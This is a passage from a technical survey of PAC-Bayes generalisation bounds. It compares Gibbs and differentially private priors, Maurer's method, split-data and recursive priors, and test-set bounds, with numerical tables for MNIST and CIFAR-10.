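Unlike the kl bound, this bound has no ln n term, but it divides the KL term by √n instead of n. With n = 60,000, a KL term of 300 adds 1.2 to this bound, which makes it vacuous, but adds only 0.005 to the right-hand side of the kl bound.

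The result is most useful when the posterior is the Gibbs prior itself. The KL term is then zero, and the gap between risk and empirical risk is of order 1/√n + τ/n. A kl bound with Pinsker's inequality gives the same rate except for an extra factor of √(ln n) on the first term. When the training error is close to zero, inverting kl exactly gives the much faster rate (ln n)/n + τ²/n². For n = 60,000, τ = √n and no training errors, the 2020 bound limits the risk to 0.041, while a kl bound can limit it to about 0.0002.

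For comparison, Rivasplata and colleagues derive a kl bound from the fact that one draw from the Gibbs distribution is private with ε = 2τ/n. The derivation uses their version of the Dziugaite–Roy theorem, which is false when only the draws are private. The lookup-table counterexample to that theorem is a Gibbs prior with τ = 0.05n, so a kl bound for Gibbs priors needs a different proof.

### Group privacy

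The group-privacy argument in the appendix of the 2020 paper gives a valid but expensive proof. If one draw from P_S is ε-private, replacing P_S by the prior for a fixed sample costs a factor of at most e^(nε) in ξ, so for the kl bound

ξ ≤ e^(nε) · 2√n.

This adds ε to the right-hand side of the ordinary bound. The max-information argument adds only about ε²/2, but it requires everything that determines the prior to come from a private algorithm.

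### Maurer's method

Maurer limits ξ without comparing the prior for S with the prior for a completely different sample. Write the density of P_S, relative to a base measure that does not depend on the sample, as e^g(h, S), so that g is the log-density. Then ξ is the integral over h of E_S[e^(f + g)]. For each h, let ḡ(h) be the mean of g(h, S) over samples, and write g as ḡ plus a deviation. By Jensen's inequality, e^ḡ(h) is at most the average density E_S[e^g(h, S)], which integrates to 1 over h. Therefore

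ln ξ ≤ the maximum over h of ln E_S[exp(f(S, h) + g(h, S) − ḡ(h))].

The predictor h is now fixed while the sample varies, as in the ordinary proof. The prior's dependence on the data enters only through the deviation of g from its mean. This deviation is a function of n independent examples, so standard concentration inequalities apply. If such a function has mean zero and changes by at most a when one example is replaced, then the mean of its exponential is at most e^(na²/8).

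Maurer calls the method's subjects Hamiltonian algorithms, after the term in physics for the quantity in the exponent of a Gibbs distribution. Let c be the largest change in that exponent when one example changes. The normalising constant can add another c, so the log-density changes by at most 2c. With f = u · (L(h) − L̂(h)) for a constant u > 0, this gives

ln ξ ≤ (n/8) · (u/n + 2c)².

Choosing the best u shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a single predictor H drawn from P_S satisfies

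L(H) ≤ L̂(H) + c + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The conditions are independent examples and losses between 0 and 1. For the Gibbs distribution c is τ/n.

A variant of the bound is smaller when H makes few training errors. With a = c² + ln(1/δ)/n, it is

L(H) ≤ L̂(H) + 2√(L̂(H) · a) + 5.83a.

Maurer gives the constant as 5, but it should be 5.83. When L̂(H) is 0, his starting inequality is L ≤ 2√(La) + a, which allows L to be as large as (1 + √2)²a, or about 5.83a.

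The table gives limits on the gap between risk and empirical risk for one draw from the Gibbs distribution, with n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05.

| τ | 2020 bound | 2020 bound with the repaired lemma | Maurer | Maurer, no training errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 245 | 0.041 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| 3,000 | 0.224 | 0.040 | 0.055 | 0.015 |
| 30,000 | 2.0 | 0.265 | 0.505 | 1.5 |

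Maurer's bound depends on δ only through √(ln(1/δ)/n), whereas the 2020 bound contains ln(1/δ)/√n, which is larger for small δ. The repaired lemma gives a smaller limit at high τ because its τ term is only τ/(2n).

Maurer also extends the method to unbounded losses with sub-Gaussian tails, meaning large deviations are at least as rare as under a normal distribution. If ρ bounds the spread of the loss for every predictor, the bound on the gap for a Gibbs draw becomes ρ · (2ρτ/n + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n)).

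### A quadratic cost for private draws

If one draw from P_S is ε-private, then replacing an example changes the log-density by at most ε, which is exactly the kind of condition Maurer's method requires. Neither paper states the resulting kl bound, but it follows in a few steps. Hölder's inequality separates the average of e^(f + g − ḡ) into one factor for f and one for g − ḡ. For any constant p > 1 fixed in advance, take f = (n/p) · kl. Then, for n of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior Q satisfies

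kl(L̂(Q), L(Q)) ≤ (p · KL(Q, P_S) + ln(2√n) + p · ln(1/δ)) / n + p²ε² / (8(p − 1)).

At p = 2 the privacy penalty is ε²/2, the same leading term as in the Dziugaite–Roy theorem, but the KL term is doubled. A smaller p reduces the weight on the KL term and increases the privacy penalty. The table compares the right-hand sides for n = 60,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| KL term | Whole prior private (2018 theorem) | Draw private, group privacy | Draw private, p = 2 | Draw private, best p |
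|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 300 | 0.011 | 0.105 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| 3,000 | 0.056 | 0.150 | 0.105 | 0.069 |
| 30,000 | 0.506 | 0.600 | 1.005 | 0.553 |

With the best p, the bound adds about ε · √(KL/(2n)) + ε²/4 to KL/n, which is quadratic in ε only when the KL term is small compared with n. For larger KL terms, any valid bound must add an amount linear in ε. In the lookup-table counterexample, where the KL term is 0.6685n and ε is 0.1, a valid bound must add at least 0.024, and this one adds 0.06. A learner can choose p after seeing the sample by taking a union bound over a short list of values, which loosens the bound only slightly.

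### Gaussian priors around the actual output

Maurer also bounds ξ for a Gaussian prior centred on the actual output A(S) of a stable algorithm, where the 2018 theorem used the expected output. The log-density now contains a squared distance, and replacing one example can change this by an unlimited amount when h is far away. Maurer therefore compares the prior with the Gaussian around the expected output and bounds the exponential moment of ‖A(S) − E[A(S)]‖². This step requires 12nβ_n² ≤ σ², where β_n is the hypothesis sensitivity and σ² the variance of the prior. For n above 8 and losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior Q satisfies

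kl(L̂(Q), L(Q)) ≤ (2KL(Q, P_S) + 6V/σ² + ln(2√n) + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n,

where V is the mean squared distance of A(S) from its expected value.

The condition on σ² already makes 6V/σ² at most 0.5, so a V far below its worst case nβ_n² barely changes the numerator. The condition can also be demanding, although Maurer describes it as mild. For the support vector machine, β_n is at most 2/(λn), where λ is the penalty constant, so the condition becomes n ≥ 48/(λ²σ²). At σ² = 0.1, this requires 48,000 examples for λ = 0.1 and 4.8 million for λ = 0.01. None of the three support vector machine settings in the earlier table, which had n = 10,000, meets the condition.

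The doubled KL term is also avoidable. The Gaussian around the expected output is a legitimate fixed prior, and the 2018 concentration result limits its distance from the one around A(S). Let D be that limit, in units of σ. The correction that Dziugaite and Roy used for centres close to a private one then gives a numerator of

KL(Q, P_S) + D√(2KL(Q, P_S)) + D²/2 + ln(2√n/δ),

with a failure probability of 2δ and no condition on σ. For the support vector machine with λ = 0.01, n = 10,000 and σ² = 0.1, D is 14. If the KL term is 1,000, the three terms before the logarithm add up to about 1,730, compared with 2,000 for the doubled KL term alone in Maurer's bound.

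The 2018 paper has no comparable alternative to Maurer's bound for a single draw. If H comes from the Gaussian around A(S), then with probability at least 1 − δ its risk exceeds its empirical risk by at most √((3V/σ² + ln(1/δ))/n). With n = 48,000 and δ = 0.05, this is at most 0.008 whenever the condition holds. For noise with density proportional to exp(−‖h − A(S)‖/σ), changing one example changes the exponent by at most β_n/σ, so the gap is at most β_n/σ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) for any σ. In high dimensions, however, these noise vectors are much longer than Gaussian ones.

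Adding privacy noise to the prior's centre made the certified networks of the previous section inaccurate. These methods do not need that noise, but the learner must know how much one example can change the prior's density. For a Gaussian centred on trained weights, this requires a bound on hypothesis sensitivity, which is still missing for deep networks. For a Gibbs prior, the bound on the change in density is 2τ/n, but sampling from the prior and computing the KL term are both hard.

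### Gibbs posteriors at low temperature

When the posterior equals the prior, the bounds for Gibbs distributions in this section depend only on τ, n and δ, so, like the Lever bound, they become useless once τ is well above n. Maurer wrote in 2024 that his method was unlikely to work in that regime without very strong assumptions. He returned to the problem with Mirzaei and Pontil in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025), this time using a fixed prior.

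Let m(s) be the mean training loss of the Gibbs distribution at inverse temperature s. The derivative of −ln Z with respect to s is m(s), where Z is the normalising constant. Integrating it gives

KL(Q_τ, P) = ∫₀^τ (m(s) − m(τ)) ds,

where Q_τ is the Gibbs posterior and P the fixed prior. The KL term is therefore the area between the curve of training losses and its final level. Two networks can both reach zero training loss at τ and have very different areas, because the loss falls quickly on real labels and slowly on random ones. If a draw from Q_τ has no training loss and the area is A, its risk is at most 2(A + ln(2√n/δ))/n. With n = 8,000 and δ = 0.05, an area of 400 gives 0.10, while an area of 4,000 gives a vacuous 1.0.

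Starting the same integral at τ₁ instead of 0 gives the KL divergence from Q_τ to an empirical Gibbs prior at τ₁. A learner could therefore remove the area below τ₁, where the losses are highest, but the bound would then include a penalty for the data-dependent prior. Maurer and colleagues do not try this combination.

The bound extends to training processes that start from the prior and gradually approach the Gibbs distribution. Harel and colleagues showed in 2026 that the KL term for such processes never exceeds τ times the prior's mean training loss. The refined bound replaces a share of this limit with the area under the loss curve, and that share grows as the process converges.

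In practice, the sampler's steps are too large for a rigorous bound. The smallest network in the experiments has 392,500 weights, and the theory would require step sizes of about 10⁻⁷ even under optimistic assumptions. Maurer and colleagues therefore calibrate the area by training the same network on random labels. They find the factor that scales the measured area so that the bound reaches the known error rate, and then scale the area for the true labels by the same factor. On two-class problems with 8,000 training examples, the factor was 0.77 for MNIST and 0.89 for CIFAR-10.

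On ten-class MNIST, the calibrated bound was 0.247 for a fully connected network with a test error of 0.034, and 0.203 for a convolutional network with a test error of 0.018. The best published certificates for the same architectures with a data-independent prior were 0.316 and 0.217, for networks with test errors of 0.092 and 0.051. Those certificates are proved, but the calibrated bounds depend on the assumption that the sampler's inaccuracy distorts the KL term by the same factor for true and random labels. Maurer and colleagues support this assumption with a sketch for Bayesian linear regression and with experiments, in which the calibrated bound was always above the test error.

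## Private priors compared with held-out data

A learner who trains a private prior uses the same examples for the prior and the bound, so the bound includes a penalty for this overlap. The learner can avoid the penalty by splitting the sample, training the prior on one part and computing the bound on the rest. Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor proposed this in 2007, and Parrado-Hernández and colleagues developed it further in 2012. The tightest PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks now rely on this split.

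### Splitting the sample

The held-out approach splits the n examples into S₁ and S₂, of sizes n₁ and n₂, and trains the prior P on S₁ by any method. Because P does not depend on S₂, the ordinary theorem applies to S₂. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet, 2022) gives the resulting bound, which is the ordinary one with n₂ in place of n and the empirical risk measured on S₂ alone. The posterior may still depend on all n examples.

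The held-out method needs no noise and no limit on how far one example can move the prior. If the prior is a lookup table that memorises S₁, the table errs on about half of S₂, and the bound is correctly above 0.5.

Giving part of the sample to the prior leaves fewer examples in the bound's denominator. If the empirical risk stays the same, this tightens the bound only when the KL term falls by a larger fraction than the sample does. With 60,000 examples, an error of 0.02 and a KL term of 3,000, the ordinary bound is 0.099. Giving half the examples to the prior tightens it if the KL term drops below about 1,500, and a KL term of 300 would give 0.047. A private prior with ε = 0.1 and the same KL term of 300 would give 0.041, because it keeps all 60,000 examples in the denominator and adds 108 to the numerator for max-information. In practice, the noise prevents a private prior from coming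 as close to the posterior as a prior trained on held-out data.

### A prior that beats the oracle

The oracle prior, the average of the algorithm's posteriors over all samples, gives the smallest expected linear bound of any prior that does not depend on the sample. Dziugaite and colleagues showed that a prior conditioned on part of the sample can give a smaller one. Their data-dependent oracle prior averages the posteriors over the samples that share the part S₁. The average KL term is then the conditional mutual information I(h; S₂ | S₁), which measures how much information the chosen predictor h gives about the rest of the sample, S₂, once S₁ is known.

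The conditioned prior gives the smaller expected bound when

I(h; S)/n − I(h; S₂ | S₁)/n₂ ≥ 2(1 − β) · B + ln(1/δ) · n₁/(n · n₂).

Here β is the constant in the linear bound, and B is the average amount by which the empirical risk on S₂ exceeds that on the whole sample. B is zero if the learner picks S₁ at random. (The main text of the paper prints n₂ in place of n in the last term, but the derivation in its appendix gives n.)

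Their example is a linear classifier trained on 100 points. Each input consists of a signal, whose sign is the label, and 1,000 coordinates of pure noise. The algorithm makes one pass over the data, adding the t-th input scaled by 1/t to the weights, and then adds Gaussian noise. The first input accounts for 61% of the variance that the noise coordinates add to the weights, and the first 24 account for 98%. A prior built without these inputs cannot predict their noise.

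With the oracle prior, the expected bound is at least 1.1, which is vacuous. When the first 24 points are used to choose the prior, the expected bound is about 0.15. The constants printed in the paper do not reproduce the 1.1, since added noise of variance 4 gives a lower limit of only 0.32. A variance of 1 gives 1.06 for the oracle prior and about 0.10 after 24 points, so the oracle bound is still vacuous and the bound using 24 points is still much smaller.

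A purely private prior computed from the whole sample cannot produce this improvement if the posterior depends on the sample alone. Let Y be the private output. By the chain rule for mutual information, the average KL term is at least I(h; S) − I(h; Y), and I(h; Y) is at most I(S; Y), the information Y contains about the sample. Because Y is private, I(S; Y) is at most nε²/8, and the max-information penalty is at least that large. The KL term and the penalty therefore add up to at least I(h; S) on average, which is the average KL term under the oracle prior. Splitting avoids this limit because it removes the most influential examples from the bound.

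### Split priors for neural networks

Dziugaite and colleagues trained neural networks with stochastic gradient descent on the whole sample and centred a Gaussian posterior on the final weights. They centred the prior on the weights from a second run that used only the first part of the data. Both runs processed that part first and in the same order, so they were identical at the start of training. This matters because much of the variation between runs arises early.

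The researchers also estimated the conditioned oracle prior by giving the second run fresh examples in place of the missing ones. Once the prior had 40% of the data, the fresh examples no longer brought its centre closer to the posterior's. The best error bound on MNIST was about 11%, compared with 46% for the best earlier published bound. The bound became looser the longer they trained the posterior, because late training moved the weights in ways the prior did not predict.

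The posterior was then trained to minimise the bound itself. For a network with two hidden layers of 600 units, a prior centred on the random starting weights gave a bound of 0.303 and a test error of 0.116. A prior trained on 70% of MNIST gave a bound of 0.031 and a test error of 0.022. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network had a bound of about 0.23 and an error of about 0.20, compared with an error of 0.16 after ordinary training.

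Errors in these experiments fell until the prior had about 90% of the data. However, *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021) compared splits on six datasets and found that the best share may depend on the dataset. It also reported promising results from holding back a small part of the prior's data to validate the prior.

### The comparison with a test set

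If the prior is trained on most of the data and the posterior hardly moves from it, the remaining examples serve mainly to test the prior. A learner could then train on S₁ and test on S₂ instead. In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) call the use of PAC-Bayes in such experiments "an unduly complex way to get test bounds". They note that a tight bound needs a prior that already generalises well and usually has a small variance, which forces the posterior to stay near the prior.

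Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, tested the objection on CIFAR-10. They measured the error of the prior alone on the data not used to train it, then applied Hoeffding's inequality. The resulting bound was as tight as earlier PAC-Bayes bounds with split-data priors, and in some cases tighter.

Suppose a network mislabels 200 of 10,000 held-out examples. The binomial tail bound is the largest risk at which 200 or fewer errors would have a probability of at least δ. The Chernoff bound is slightly looser and solves kl(0.02, p) = ln(1/δ)/10,000 for p. The table gives both bounds for δ = 0.05, along with the PAC-Bayes bound on the same 10,000 examples.

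| Method | Risk at most |
|---|---|
| Binomial tail | 0.0225 |
| Chernoff | 0.0236 |
| PAC-Bayes, posterior equal to the prior | 0.0262 |
| PAC-Bayes, KL term of 10 | 0.0297 |
| Hoeffding | 0.0322 |

Even when the posterior equals the prior, the PAC-Bayes bound is looser than the Chernoff bound because of the extra ln(2√n₂) in its numerator. Moving the posterior away from the prior improves the PAC-Bayes bound only if the error falls by enough to outweigh the larger KL term. A test set can also be reused to some extent. If the learner picks the best of 1,000 networks by their errors on these 10,000 examples, a union bound raises the Chernoff bound only to 0.027.

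This is a hard standard for a private prior to meet. To reach 0.0236 with 60,000 examples and the same empirical risk, the KL term and the max-information could total at most about 8. For the best private prior that Lampert and colleagues trained on MNIST, the total was nearly 1,500.

### When every example counts

A learner that holds out a test set has less data to train on, which hardly matters with 60,000 examples but matters a great deal with 30. If a learner with 30 examples holds out 10 and makes no errors on them, its test-set bound is 0.26. A PAC-Bayes posterior can be trained on all 30, and if it also makes no errors on them, its bound is smaller whenever the KL term is below 3.6.

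In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) compared PAC-Bayes and test-set bounds on artificial one-dimensional classification tasks with 30 to 60 examples. To see how tight each approach could be, they trained the learning algorithm, the prior and the form of the bound on many similar tasks. PAC-Bayes was competitive with the Chernoff test-set bound, but the binomial tail test-set bound gave better guarantees.

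Foong and colleagues traced part of the gap to the method of proof. Most PAC-Bayes bounds compare empirical risk with risk through some convex function, such as kl. They proved that no choice of this function gives an expected bound below the one obtained by deleting ln(2√n) from the kl bound. When the posterior equals the prior, that limit is the Chernoff bound, so bounds proved this way cannot match the binomial tail bound.

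Picard-Weibel and colleagues give an example in which the posterior does far more than test the prior again. There are two predictors and 500 examples, and one predictor makes no mistakes while the other is wrong half the time. A prior with equal weights has an empirical risk of 0.25. The Gibbs posterior puts almost all its weight on the better predictor, which adds only ln 2 to the KL term, and its risk bound is 0.062. A prior that puts all its weight on a single predictor with an empirical risk of 0.1 has a lower average risk but gives a worse bound, 0.155. Giving enough weight to very good predictors therefore matters more for a prior than having a low average risk.

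### Recursive priors

Splitting also discards information about the prior itself. As Seldin points out, the bound's denominator counts only the examples used for the posterior, so a prior trained on 30 examples gets the same treatment as one trained on 30,000. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, found a way to keep this information. Let P be a prior trained on S₁, let Q be the posterior, and let γ be a constant between 0 and 1 chosen without looking at S₂. Then

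L(Q) = [L(Q) − γ · L(P)] + γ · L(P).

The learner bounds the two parts separately:

- For L(P), the learner treats P as a posterior and compares it with a fixed prior P₀, so this bound can use all n examples, including those in S₁ that trained P.
- The bracket is the excess loss of Q over a scaled-down loss of P. The learner bounds it on S₂, with P as the prior.

The ordinary kl bound would be loose for the excess loss because it cannot exploit a small variance. For each example in S₂, the learner therefore draws one predictor from P and subtracts γ times its loss from the loss of a predictor drawn from Q. This difference is −γ, 0, 1 − γ or 1. Wu and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of three binary variables and apply a kl bound to each.

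The learner can repeat the step by splitting S₁ again and bounding L(P) using an even earlier prior. Wu and colleagues used γ = 1/2 and up to eight steps. The first steps had 469 examples each, and the last had 30,000. In the eight-step run on MNIST, the first prior had a bound of 0.612, but each later step halved its weight, so it contributed only 0.005 to the final bound. The KL term per example fell from 0.031 at the second step to 0.0006 at the last.

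The table compares these results with three alternatives. The third row uses a method that Mhammedi and colleagues proposed in 2019. The learner also trains a single reference classifier on S₁ and bounds the posterior's excess loss relative to that classifier.

| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prior, all data in the bound | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
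| Prior trained on half the data | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
| The same, with excess loss | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Recursive, two steps | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursive, eight steps | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

With only two steps, the recursive bound is looser than the excess-loss bound, although the classifier is more accurate. The recursive bound's advantage comes from repeating the step more times. However, the baselines are weak, since Dziugaite and colleagues had already obtained a bound of 0.031 on MNIST with a split prior. The experiments therefore show that recursion helps under a given training set-up, but they do not produce the tightest known bound.

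### Certificates on the same datasets

The choice of method depends on the learner's purpose. Dziugaite and colleagues concede that someone who only wants the tightest bound on a classifier's risk should train on most of the data and test on the small remainder. Such a test shows that the classifier generalises but does not help explain why. Dziugaite and colleagues argue that a split-data PAC-Bayes bound is more informative, because its posterior depends on the whole sample and the size of its KL term shows how predictable training is once part of the data is known.

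Lotfi and colleagues reply that such a bound explains only the step from prior to posterior, and not the training that produced the prior, where most of the learning takes place. They therefore prefer priors chosen without data. Their prior gives more weight to networks that compress well. A network described by l bits has a KL term of at most l ln 2 + 2 ln l, or about 5,560 for one kilobyte. To make networks compressible, they trained them within a random low-dimensional subspace of the weights and rounded the coordinates to a few learned values. The bounds became worse when they shuffled the pixels of the images, as one would expect from an explanation based on structure in the data.

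García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural networks*, also do not use split priors. They say that on CIFAR-10 the method becomes equivalent to training and testing on separate data. Their priors are Gaussians centred on random starting weights. They improved the bounds by converting the training loss to an estimate of the error rate and by computing the exact gradient of the inverted kl bound, where earlier work had used the gradient of a looser formula. They describe their CIFAR-10 bounds as the first nonvacuous ones for neural networks, but Lotfi and colleagues had already obtained a bound of 0.582 with compressed networks.

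The table compares these certificates with those from private priors. Lotfi and colleagues list the figures for *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020), which introduced several training objectives used in later work. Network architectures and confidence levels differ between rows.

| Source | Prior | MNIST, risk at most | CIFAR-10, risk at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| García-Pérez and colleagues | Chosen without data | 0.315 | 0.738 |
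| Lampert and colleagues | Private, trained on all the data | 0.233 | 0.716 |
| Wu and colleagues | Recursive | 0.158 | – |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Chosen without data, compressed network | 0.116 | 0.582 |
| Dziugaite and colleagues | Trained on part of the data | 0.031 | 0.23 |
| *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* | Trained on part of the data | 0.015 | 0.167 |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Trained on part of the data, compressed network | 0.014 | 0.166 |

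Private priors give tighter bounds than data-free Gaussian priors but much looser ones than the compressed networks, whose bounds also use every training example and need no privacy. On MNIST, split priors give bounds about fifteen times smaller than private priors do.

With private priors, Lampert and colleagues certify the whole learning process, including the training of the prior, in the network's original weights, an advantage the table does not show. Because that process is noisy DP-SGD, their bounds explain why the noisy networks generalise, but not why a network trained without noise on the same data does.
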